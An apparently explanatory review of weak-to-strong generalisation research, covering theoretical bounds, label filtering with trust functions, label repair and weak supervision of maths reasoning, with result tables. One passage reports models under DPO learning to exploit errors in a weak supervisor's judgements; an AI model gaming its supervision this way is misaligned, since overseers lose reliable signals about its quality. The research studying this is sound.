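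For three typical functions, the guaranteed region extended only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, depending on the function, but in simulations students succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees.

The researchers also tested real language models. As students, they used 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained these students on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, with one-billion-parameter models as teachers. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their teachers. Later versions improved and then fluctuated around a plateau. This is the most direct evidence that the ability to beat a teacher comes from pretraining, since the student's size and design stayed the same throughout.

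Yao and colleagues also found that a linear classifier's accuracy on a saved version's representations predicted weak-to-strong performance better than that version's pretraining loss did. This is not very surprising, because the students in this experiment were themselves linear classifiers on fixed representations. Pretraining is not strictly necessary in theory, since the simple networks that Oh and colleagues analysed had none.

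In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study how training makes vague pretrained knowledge more exact. Their reward model scores a prompt together with a response. The true score is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on one direction, or feature. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for each feature to a small subspace of s dimensions inside a much larger space, but the student has not yet learned the exact direction. The weak teacher has learned one of the tasks well.

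The student generates examples from the relevant subspace, the teacher scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^(3/2) and does not depend on the size of the full space. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a subspace of 128, the relevant parts of the student reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) with the correct feature within 10,000 steps. The student also kept its knowledge of a second, related task. With ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, the student had not finished learning the first feature after 20 million steps and had lost much of what it knew about the second task.

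The two procedures also drew their examples differently, and only one transformed the labels, so the difference in their results does not mean that weak labels are better than correct ones. It would be fairer to credit much of that difference to the student's choice of examples.

Awano and Suzuki also use "surpass" more narrowly than Burns and colleagues do. Their student surpasses its teacher by learning the teacher's task while keeping other abilities that the teacher never had. On the task itself, their theorem does not guarantee that the student's alignment error is lower than the teacher's, and it requires a teacher that is already quite accurate. The analysis covers only the student's internal features, so it does not show that the final scores are right. They note that training the output layer on this teacher's scores would tend to erase the contribution of the other tasks.

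### What the teacher cannot represent

A weak teacher that cannot detect irony will give an essay the same mark with or without it, even when the irony deserves credit. A strong student may recognise irony perfectly, but training on those marks teaches it to give irony no weight, so the weak supervision fails to elicit a skill the student already has.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, express this as a formula. They measure the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of its ceiling model. Apart from small error terms, they find:

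gap = ‖Pₛ(I − P_w)y‖²

Here y is the list of correct answers, scaled for its length. P_w keeps the part of y that the teacher's main representations can express, and I − P_w keeps the part they cannot. Pₛ then keeps as much of that second part as the student can express. The gap is therefore what the student could have learned from correct labels but the teacher could not. Making the student more capable can widen the gap, because the student may then be able to express more of what the teacher cannot.

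The same paper has a worked example that separates the errors a student copies from those it drops. The student's representation contains the correct answer y exactly, while the teacher's contains y mixed with noise. The teacher's best prediction is 0.6y plus some noise, with an average squared error of 0.40. Consistently predicting only 60 per cent of the true value accounts for 0.16 of this error, and the noise accounts for the other 0.24. The student copies the underestimate because it can express 0.6y perfectly, but it has no general way to express the noise, so its error on new examples is 0.16.

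These numbers fit the misfit inequality exactly, as 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. But in this example the student matches almost every label it trained on, including the wrong ones, and the disagreement of 0.24 appears only on new examples. Xue and colleagues use this to criticise the neighbour-based explanation, in which a student improves only if it fails to fit the wrong labels during training. Anyone using disagreement as a sign of improvement should therefore measure it on examples the student has not trained on.

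The formula also led to a practical measure that estimates, without using correct answers, how much of the student's representation the teacher's representation does not cover. This measure correlated strongly with the student's error across experiments with 150 small transformers and 52 language models, even when the researchers fine-tuned whole models and had to use rough substitutes for the quantities in the theory. But it requires access to the teacher's internal representations, which researchers have for a small language model but not for a person.

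### The teacher's accuracy and calibration

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that in classification the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most C√D, which limits how much the student can improve on its teacher. Here C is a constant and D is the KL divergence between their predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how much they disagree.

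Naive fine-tuning works by reducing D, which also reduces the largest possible gain. This is one way to understand why stopping early helped in the 2023 experiments. But disagreement does not guarantee an improvement, because the same value of D allows the student to be worse than its teacher by as much as it allows it to be better.

The paper has a similar result for calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. With two possible answers, the student's average calibration error is within √(1 − e^(−D)) of the teacher's. If D is 0.01, this margin is about 0.10, so if the teacher's error is 0.15, the student's is between about 0.05 and 0.25. If D is 0.1, the margin grows to 0.31, which is too wide to be much use. The result mainly shows that a student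 that closely imitates an overconfident teacher will also be overconfident.

In tests on small GPT-2 and Pythia models with harmlessness data, better teachers generally produced more accurate students. But larger students tended to be worse calibrated, and as teacher size increased, the student's calibration error fell and then rose. This matters for any method that uses the student's confidence to decide which labels to trust.

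### Long answers with no single right version

Open-ended writing breaks the assumptions behind the misfit inequality, which needs one correct answer and a meaningful way to measure distance from it. If someone asks whether to leave a job, the teacher might suggest talking to the manager first, while the student suggests looking at other openings first. The two answers disagree a great deal, but both may be good advice, so the disagreement doesn't show whether the student has improved.

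Open-ended outputs are also hard to blend. Averaging two reasonable marks gives a reasonable mark, but joining half of one research plan to half of another usually doesn't produce a coherent plan. Treating a model as a probability distribution over possible texts would avoid this, because a blend of two models would then produce a text from one or the other. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's cross-entropy result could in principle apply to such distributions, but it would need a single correct distribution as its ground truth, and nobody knows how often an ideal adviser should recommend each option.

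The voting explanation needs a fixed list of labels, so that similar examples can share one. If a weak teacher writes five different essays on similar questions, the student has no majority to follow. Asking only whether a response is acceptable restores fixed labels, but similar long responses can need different ones. For example, only one of two programs may work even if they differ by a single character. A student that treats them alike will be wrong about one of them, so the robustness that corrected errors in the film reviews would spread errors here.

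Yao and colleagues' pretraining theory assumes that a numerical answer depends on one direction in the data, and their language model tests cover only preferences. They leave mathematical reasoning and code generation to future work. The formula from Xue and colleagues also predicts a single number. But the underlying problem probably also arises in open-ended work, because a teacher who cannot recognise a good research idea provides no labels that favour good ideas.

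Awano and Suzuki come closest to open-ended output. Their model scores each response separately, so many different responses can score highly. But they assume that a true score exists and that it splits neatly into tasks, and they replace actual text with random vectors and language models with two-layer networks. In this setting, they prove that a student can find the feature its teacher is scoring. None of the proofs described here concerns text that the student writes itself. A proof about scoring would not settle how well the student writes, because these results concern typical examples, not the ones a model finds when it searches for high scores.

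## Can bad labels be filtered out, and what does filtering cost?

A weak teacher that is right 60 per cent of the time will label about 6,000 of 10,000 questions correctly. Fine-tuning often needs only a couple of thousand examples, so the teacher may already have produced enough correct labels to train the student, but nobody knows which ones they are. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) therefore treats weak-to-strong generalisation mainly as a problem of choosing data. It keeps the student and its training procedure the same and changes only which weak labels the student trains on.

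Filtering can raise label purity, the fraction of retained labels that are correct, but it can't produce a correct label for a question the teacher always gets wrong.

### Confidence and agreement

The easiest sign of a bad label to obtain is low confidence from the teacher. Researchers can measure confidence by the probability the teacher gave to its answer, or by prompting it to rate its confidence. They can also keep a label only if two teachers independently give the same answer. A third option is to train a separate predictor of whether the teacher is right, using its activations, the internal numbers it computes while answering. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this predictor a trust function.

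They compared these signals on five multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Every method kept the same number of examples, at most 2,000 per test. The teachers were OLMo2-1B, with an average accuracy of 43.1 per cent, and Qwen3-0.6B, with 52.6. The table gives the larger students' average accuracy in per cent.

| Student | Untrained | Unfiltered labels | Confidence | Confidence, five solved examples in prompt | Two teachers agree | Trust function | Ground truth |
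|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Filtering labels by the teacher's confidence was hardly better than not filtering. It worked much better when the teacher's prompt included five solved examples, which brought it within 0.6 points of the trust function for the Qwen students. Filtering by agreement between two teachers helped the OLMo students, but the Qwen students did worse than with unfiltered labels. Two teachers can agree because they make the same mistake, and they are also more likely to agree on easy questions, which may teach the student little.

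Several weak teachers can also combine their answers to produce better labels, instead of voting on which labels to keep. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adapts a classic technique called boosting. The researchers train one small model on labelled data, find the tokens (fragments of text) that it gets wrong, and train the next model on a sample that favours those tokens. They train up to five models this way. To label a new question, they combine the models' probabilities for each next token, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

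With three-billion-parameter teachers and a seven-billion-parameter student, the combined labels raised the student's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 56.7 to 58.7 per cent, against a ceiling of 59.4. The student also trained on the teachers' own correctly labelled data, which alone brought it to 56.0 per cent. Weak labels from a single teacher therefore added only 0.7 points, while those from the combined teachers added 2.7.

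The benefit was smaller when the teachers had learned only from easy ARC questions and had to label hard ones. Accuracy rose from 45.4 to 46.7 per cent, against a ceiling of 51.2. Boosting also slows labelling, because every model has to process every token. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions, where they could match the generated text to the nearest option.

### Asking whether the student already knows

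The teacher's label is unnecessary when the student can already answer the question correctly. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues train the student to predict whether it can answer a question. The training data for this prediction are the student's answers to ARC questions, marked against ground truth. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer where the predicted chance of being right is above 0.8, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

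With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, this method gained about 2.5 points over naive fine-tuning on each of SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA. Removing the prediction step lowered scores by between 0.7 and 2.5 points, so the step accounted for most of the gain on CosmosQA but less of the gain on SciQ. With GPT-2 as the teacher, BoolQ accuracy reached only 68.6 per cent, far below the ceiling of 89.9.

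As with the confidence loss, a student that is sure of a wrong answer will train on it. The prediction therefore has to be reliable on the new task, but its reliability varied widely. The usual measure is AUC, which here is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen question the student can answer higher than a randomly chosen one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5. A predictor trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and 0.64 on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On the maths problems in GSM8K it scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, although a predictor trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.69. Lang and colleagues describe the transfer as decent, which is fair for science and reading questions but not for maths.

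### Predicting correctness from the teacher's activations

To build a trust function, researchers have the teacher answer one set of questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong. They then train a small neural network to predict the mark from the teacher's activations at the last token of its answer. On the target task, where the student's training data has no known answers, the network gives each weak label a score between 0 and 1. The researchers train the student on the highest-scoring labels.

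How well filtering works depends on which activations are used. In chess tests with Qwen3-0.6B, the AUC was 0.96 for the teacher's final layer but 0.77 for its first. Using the last token of the question instead of the last token of the answer reduced the AUC to 0.74. This suggests that the useful information appears as the teacher produces its answer, and reflects more than the question's apparent difficulty. Using the activations adds little computation, because the teacher has to process every question anyway.

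For the multiple-choice tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and used it on five other datasets. Students trained on the selected labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on ground truth in five of eight cases, better in one and worse in two. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call an indistinguishable result "near-lossless", but a statistical test can miss a real difference.

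The filter's quality varied widely across the datasets in these averages. With the Qwen teacher, the AUC was at least 0.997 on OpenBookQA and the two ARC datasets, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to the size of MMLU's training data, about 100,000 questions. Overlap may also explain it, because MMLU's training split includes questions taken from ARC and OpenBookQA. If the trust function learned from the answers to those questions, SciQ and SocialIQA are fairer tests.

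### Recovery and PGR

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery" instead of PGR. Recovery replaces the teacher's score in the PGR formula with the score of the student before any training:

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ground truth − untrained student)

PGR and recovery differ greatly when the student starts far ahead of its teacher. In the multiple-choice experiment, the teacher scored 52.6, the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 79.4, and the same model trained on ground truth scored 87.0. The untrained model already has a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78 before training on any weak labels. Training on unfiltered labels raises the score to 86.0, which is a PGR of 0.97 but a recovery of only (86.0 − 79.4) / (87.0 − 79.4) = 0.87. Recovery is the better measure here because it counts only the improvement over the untrained student.

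Recovery makes the chess results look better than they are, though, because learning the answer format counts towards it. Untrained models scored zero on the chess puzzles, often because they did not write a valid move. OLMo2-13B scored 41.5 per cent after training on filtered labels and 54.5 after training on ground truth, a recovery of 76 per cent. Its teacher, which the researchers had briefly trained to produce moves, scored 28.5, so the PGR is 13 / 26, or 50 per cent.

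The ground-truth score in both formulas is also limited, because it comes from a student trained on the same number of examples as the others, but without selecting them by trust score. Another student can beat that score because its examples were more useful, so a recovery above 100 per cent does not mean that weak labels are better than correct ones.

### Competition maths and spurious rewards

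For maths, the researchers trained the trust function on MATH, a set of competition problems, and used it to filter answers to the harder Omni-MATH. They then trained the students by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the label. Finally, they tested the students on AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number.

Filtering added little here. An eight-billion-parameter student solved 18.9 per cent of the AIME problems before training. Training on labels from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, which solved 4.3 per cent, raised the student's score to 26.0 per cent without filtering and 26.6 per cent with it. Ground-truth labels raised it to 27.4 per cent. Filtering therefore added 0.6 points, compared with a total gain of 8.5 points from ground truth, and it added about as much when the teacher had four or eight billion parameters. It helped a four-billion-parameter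 student more, raising its score from 19.6 to 22.0 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that the filter was less accurate, since only about 69 per cent of the retained Omni-MATH labels were correct. The comparison was also unusually demanding because the researchers drew the "unfiltered" maths examples in proportions that depended on how often the model was right at each level of difficulty. This gave the baseline some of the benefits of selection.

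Unfiltered labels may have done so well because of spurious rewards, a phenomenon in which a model improves under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are meaningless. Earlier research had found this in Qwen models trained on maths. If it happened here, much of the improvement had little to do with the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1-8B, which is reportedly much less prone to the problem, and with Gemma 3-1B as the teacher. They kept 500 of about 7,500 MATH training problems.

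The untrained Llama model scored 45.8 per cent on a separate set of MATH problems. Training on unfiltered labels reduced this to 43.0, and training on labels selected by the teacher's confidence reduced it to 41.3. Labels selected by the trust function raised it to 51.1, close to the 51.7 from ground truth. This is the paper's best evidence that selection can determine whether weak supervision works at all. About 95 per cent of the labels the trust function retained were correct, which may explain much of the contrast with the AIME results. But the teacher scored 43.5, only about two points below the untrained student, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervision across a wide capability gap.

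### Easier puzzles or cleaner labels?

In several cases in chess, students trained on the filtered labels did better than those trained on the correct moves. The researchers varied the puzzles and the labels separately to find out why. The next table shows the percentage of test puzzles each Qwen student solved after training on 50,000 puzzles, with Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher.

| Training data | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
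|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, teacher's moves | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles matched for difficulty, teacher's moves | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Random puzzles, correct moves | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Selected puzzles, teacher's moves | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Selected puzzles, correct moves | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |

The trust function favoured easy puzzles. The difficulty-matched row shows the effect of this preference, using puzzles with the same spread of difficulty as the selected ones but labels about as unreliable as those in a random sample. Easier puzzles account for 2.7 of the 3.3 points the smallest student gained from filtering, and about a third of the 4B student's gain. The two largest students did worse on the difficulty-matched puzzles than on random ones.

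Correct labels don't fully explain the result for the largest student either. Training on correct moves gave 39.9 per cent with random puzzles and 43.6 per cent with the selected puzzles, so the selected puzzles helped for some reason beyond their difficulty rating and the accuracy of their labels. The researchers found that the selected examples pushed the student's internal representations in more similar directions during training. This may have made learning more efficient, but the finding describes what happened more than it explains it.

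About 5 per cent of the selected moves differed from the dataset's answers, and replacing them with those answers made every student slightly worse. Many of the replaced moves led to checkmate, and the chess program Stockfish often rated them above the dataset's answers. So some of the "wrong" labels were good moves, even though researchers use chess because it has clear answers.

Filtering also improved bootstrapping, in which each student becomes the teacher of a larger one. A chain that started from Qwen3-0.6B and filtered at every step produced a 14-billion-parameter student that solved 48.2 per cent of puzzles. The same chain without filtering reached 39.1 per cent, and training on 50,000 puzzles with correct moves reached 40.0 per cent. Training the largest student directly from the smallest teacher gave 44.1 per cent with filtering, and training it directly from an eight-billion-parameter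 teacher gave 46.1 per cent. Chess suited this experiment because the dataset was large enough to train trust functions and students over several rounds, which few other tasks would allow.

The OLMo results suggest that even clean labels may not be enough. The OLMo teacher was far better at chess, and about 93 per cent of the labels retained from it were correct. Yet the seven-billion-parameter student reached only 41.2 per cent with filtered labels, compared with 52.9 per cent with ground truth. A 7 per cent error rate seems unlikely to account for a shortfall of nearly 12 points. The retained puzzles may have lacked much of what a larger student could have learned.

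### The price of a trustworthy filter

A trust function needs labelled data from a related task. In chess, 100 labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.76, 1,000 gave 0.84 and 50,000 gave 0.96. The related task must also have the same kind of answer as the target task. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. The method also depends on the teacher's activations, so it can't be applied directly to a human teacher.

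Filtering also requires choosing how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice and maths experiments, the researchers used ground truth to set that number, though not to choose the individual labels. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all kept the same number, but a real user would not have the ground truth.

For real use, the paper proposes calibrating the filter on a small sample from the target task, with correct answers. The user picks a minimum trust score, counts the errors among the sample labels above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate using Hoeffding's inequality:

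upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of sample labels above the minimum score, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate exceeds the calculated limit. Suppose a user wants 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) that no more than 10 per cent of the retained labels are wrong. If 12 of 400 retained labels are wrong, the observed rate is 3 per cent and the added margin is √(2.996 / 800), or 6.1 percentage points. The upper limit is 9.1 per cent, so the filter passes.

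If 3 of 100 retained labels are wrong, the observed error rate is still 3 per cent, but the margin grows to 12.2 points and the limit to 15.2 per cent, so the filter fails. It would fail even if all 100 labels were correct. At an observed error rate of 3 per cent, the filter needs at least 306 retained labels to pass.

In the paper's chess example, with a 10 per cent limit and 90 per cent confidence, the filter kept 16.1 per cent of the pool. At that rate, a user would need to label about 2,500 puzzles to have 400 left for calibration, and would need a pool of about 310,000 to get 50,000 training examples.

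The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to a minimum score fixed in advance, and the researchers tried 3,000 scores and chose the one that kept the most data. When they corrected for this, the lowest upper limit on the error rate they could reach was about 15 per cent, so no score passed. The actual error rate on new puzzles still stayed below 10 per cent. They suggest trying fewer scores, or choosing the score on one sample and checking it on another. Either way, the user needs correct answers from the target task, which people are expected to lack when supervising superhuman work.

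### The hard questions disappear

A weak teacher is most reliable on easy questions, so a filter that selects reliable labels will mostly keep easy questions. In the maths experiment, the trust function for the smallest teacher kept 239 of the 335 easiest Omni-MATH problems and only 14 of the 890 hardest.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, examined this effect using a different filter. The teacher answers each question ten times, reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Its most common answer becomes the label, and the share of attempts that reach that answer is its confidence. If seven of the ten give 42, the label is 42 and the confidence is 70 per cent.

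A stricter threshold made the labels more accurate, but it also reduced the average difficulty of the retained MATH questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Counting and probability questions fell from 10.8 to 4.3 per cent of the dataset. As the threshold increased, the student's accuracy rose at first and then declined, because the harm from losing questions began to outweigh the benefit of cleaner labels.

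To remedy this, the researchers first train the strong student on the labels that pass the filter. They then have this improved student answer each discarded question several times, and keep the answers it gives consistently. Finally, they retrain the original strong model on both sets of labels combined.

When Llama 3 8B taught Llama 3 70B, accuracy on GSM8K was 75.2 per cent without filtering, 80.3 after the first stage (filtering) and 81.5 after the second (bringing back the hard questions). When DeepSeek 7B taught DeepSeek 67B, accuracy rose from 62.4 to 71.1 to 72.9 per cent on GSM8K, and from 16.8 to 21.2 to 21.8 on MATH. Filtering produced most of the improvement in each case, and the second stage added between 0.6 and 1.8 points.

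In PGR, the Llama result is a rise from 7 to 120 per cent, because teacher and ceiling were less than six points apart.

The second filter was necessary, because accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same or fell by up to 1.2 points when Shi and colleagues kept all the student's answers to the discarded questions. A third round with the DeepSeek models gained another 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH at the best thresholds. But the best threshold differed between tasks, and Shi and colleagues have no automatic way to choose it.

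Repeated answers can't reveal an error that the teacher makes every time. If it makes the same error on a type of question in all ten attempts, its wrong answer gets a confidence of 100 per cent. The student trained in the first stage can then learn that error and apply it to the discarded questions. The remedy restores difficult questions but has no independent source of correct answers to them.

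### Repairing labels instead of dropping them

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, keep every question and try to improve its answer. They first train a strong model on a weak supervisor's written answers. This model then writes an alternative to each answer, and the alternative replaces the original in the dataset if the supervisor prefers it. The researchers then train a new model on the revised dataset and repeat the process.

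This uses the same kind of comparisons as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but for a different purpose. The usual approach uses them to change the model directly. Ye and colleagues tested a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from its starting point.

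The experiments used maths problems, database queries and instructions that included unsafe requests, with small models supervising models of up to 70 billion parameters. Students trained on weak supervisors' written answers outperformed those supervisors but stayed well below their own ceilings. When both the written answers and the comparisons came from a weak supervisor, DPO brought little or no further improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Repairing the dataset brought consistent gains.

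The penalty in DPO helps to explain the difference. With a small penalty, the model learned to exploit errors in the supervisor's judgements. A large penalty prevented this but kept the model close to its starting point, which already contained mistakes learned from weak answers. When the researchers replaced the weak comparisons with perfect ones on the maths task, a small penalty worked best and DPO improved the model. So unreliable feedback, rather than a general flaw in DPO, appears to have caused the failure. Repairing the data avoids this trade-off because each new model trains on the revised dataset and can differ greatly from the last one.

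Ye and colleagues also had people with little time write and compare answers for a 70-billion-parameter model, using a dataset of general instructions. Label repair again improved the model and outperformed DPO. This result matters because hurried people make different mistakes from small models, and because many instructions have no single right answer. The method doesn't need a reference answer, since a comparison only has to identify the better of two responses, but the comparison doesn't show whether that response is good.

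Repairing bad labels also has theoretical limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* analyses a method in which the strong model sees some weakly labelled examples in its prompt and then writes new labels. The theory assumes that a pretrained model has learned many "concepts", or ways of responding, and that alignment only changes how often it uses each one. The weak examples give the strong model evidence of which concept the supervisor wants.

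Suppose a supervisor always wants answers that explain their reasoning, but the weak examples are so poor that the strong model infers this only 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent, it infers that the supervisor wants a bare answer. About one new label in ten will then follow the wrong concept, and relabelling more questions in the same way won't lower that proportion. In this theory, ordinary training on weak labels also leaves a permanent error, because it averages the biases of the weak teacher with those of the pretrained model.

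The paper proves that, under its assumptions, another procedure could in principle remove the error by working backwards from the weak labels to the true mix of concepts. This procedure requires detailed knowledge of how each concept generates answers, and the paper says it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In the paper's GSM8K experiment, students trained on repaired labels did worse than students trained on good answers from a capable model, as the theory would suggest.

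### What is a correct label for open-ended work?

Most of these filters depend on a clear distinction between right and wrong answers. Good advice can vary, so a filter that counts how often the teacher gives the same answer could reject ten sensible answers because they all differ. Comparing the answers by meaning would help, but the teacher might still give the same advice nine times out of ten only because it is biased towards caution.

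The chess results suggest that it would be a mistake to treat every answer that differs from a single reference answer as wrong. Students did slightly worse when the official answer replaced other moves that were often just as good, and good advice varies much more than good chess moves do.

"Correct" could instead mean that a competent person would accept the answer. Researchers could then train a trust function on those judgements, but it would learn to predict acceptance, including any bias the judges have towards confident or flattering prose. It would also need new labelled data, because a trust function for chess worked badly on multiple-choice questions.

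Filtering long answers also requires deciding how much of an answer must be correct to keep it. A research plan might contain a good hypothesis, a sensible experiment and one fatal error in the statistics. Dropping the plan loses the good parts, but keeping it teaches the model the error. Uzunoğlu and colleagues score only final answers and leave individual reasoning steps to future work. Scoring each step would still not be enough for a plan in which every step is reasonable but the question isn't worth asking.

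## Does it work for long reasoning and many-step tasks whose results can be checked?

Weak supervision has improved strong models on multi-step maths problems and on simulated tasks such as online shopping. But training the strong model on everything its weak teacher writes works less well on these tasks than on yes-or-no questions, and sometimes leaves the strong model worse than its teacher, or worse than it was before training. The largest gains come from selecting the teacher's better attempts, which most studies do using an answer key or scores from the task environment.

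### When the label is a whole solution

A teacher that guesses at random still gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but almost none of the questions that require a number, as in GSM8K. But agreement between two models is more informative when the answer is a number. Two models can easily pick the same wrong option out of four, but they are unlikely to reach the same wrong number unless they make the same mistake.

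Errors also compound over many steps. If a teacher gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result, it will get 74 per cent of 6-step solutions right, 51 per cent of 13-step solutions, and only 8 per cent of tasks that take 50 actions.

A right answer can also follow from faulty working. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used GPT-4o to check the working in a seven-billion-parameter teacher's solutions that their method had selected for training. On GSM8K, 89.8 per cent had the right answer but only 72.5 per cent were free of errors, so about a fifth of the right answers followed wrong steps. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the figures were 46.1 and 32.0 per cent. These are estimates, since they depend on an AI judge and on samples of at most 1,000 solutions.

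Mostly sound reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the problem asks for the last digit of the number of ways to arrange up to ten nested subsets of the numbers 1 to 10. The weak teacher correctly reduced this to the last digit of 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰, but it took the last digit of 5¹⁰ to be 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 instead of 5. Anyone marking only the final answer would discard the whole page of reasoning. A student trained on this teacher's solutions used the same method and got the arithmetic right.

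### Training on solutions that teacher and student agree on

Yang and colleagues used Llama2-70b, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters, as the student. The teachers were Gemma-2b, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, with about two to seven billion parameters. Each teacher first trained on correct worked solutions to half of the training problems (7,000 for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH). The student received only the questions from the other half.

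In the first stage, the teacher writes a solution to each of these questions. The student sees four of the teacher's solutions, which may be wrong, in its prompt and writes its own solutions. The researchers keep a question only if both models reach the same final answer, then fine-tune the student on both solutions. On GSM8K, they repeat this once with the improved models.

The second stage uses the teacher's mistakes. The student answers each question ten times, and if at least six attempts reach the same answer, the method treats that answer as correct. If the teacher's answer differs, the teacher's solution becomes the rejected response in a pair, and one of the student's solutions with the majority answer becomes the preferred response. For example, one problem says that John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has ten. The teacher overlooked "twice" and answered 15,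 while the student answered 25, so the teacher's solution was rejected. If the teacher's answer matches the majority answer, the teacher's solution is preferred and one of the student's solutions with a different answer is rejected. The student trains on these pairs with DPO or a variant called ORPO.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. The student's ceiling was about 72.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Naive student | After first stage | After second stage |
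|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 72.2 |

Naive fine-tuning recovered only 8 to 22 per cent of the performance gap, while the full method recovered 84 to 102 per cent. The figures in the last column are slightly inflated, because they show the better of DPO and ORPO for each teacher, and choosing between them requires ground truth.

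Much of the improvement did not need training. Llama2-70b solved 18.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems when the prompt only asked it to think step by step. With four of Gemma's unchecked solutions in the prompt, it solved 56.5 per cent, slightly more than after the first stage of training. A better choice of four examples raised this to 64.1 per cent, almost the same as the final result. Yang and colleagues point out that good examples are difficult to find without ground truth. Still, the student could clearly do most of this maths already and mainly needed examples of solutions.

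The teacher's mistakes helped somewhat. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, DPO training on pairs that included the teacher's solutions raised the student's accuracy from 62.6 to 66.2 per cent. When the pairs came only from the student's own answers, accuracy was 62.4 per cent.

The results on MATH were much weaker. Gemma and the student agreed on only 448 of 6,000 questions, too few for the student to learn much, so the researchers added questions on which the two disagreed. Only about 30 per cent of the resulting solutions had the right answer. The naive student scored 10.0 per cent, below its teacher's 11.6. The first stage raised this to 14.2 per cent. The second stage raised it further to 16.0 with ORPO, but lowered it to 11.6 with DPO. The ceiling, set by a student trained on correct solutions, was only about 17.8 per cent.

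These experiments did not use an answer key to select the student's training data. Correct answers affected the student's training only through the teacher, which had been trained on them, as in the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues. The student therefore received only weak supervision.

### Long traces from much weaker models

Newer models write much longer chains of reasoning than Llama 2 did. Developers usually train them to do this by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, which is expensive, or by having them imitate a more capable model. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model could learn long reasoning from a less capable one instead.

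The researchers used the Qwen2.5 family, with teachers of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and students of 7, 14 and 32 billion. Only the teachers had already gone through reinforcement learning on MATH. Each teacher wrote one solution, or trace, for each of the harder MATH problems, and the student trained to reproduce it. The researchers compared training on all the traces, on those with correct answers, and on those with wrong answers. The next table gives average accuracy in per cent over five tests, four mostly mathematical and one in graduate-level science.

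| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Untrained student | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B | 7B | 50.5 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B | 14B | 54.7 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

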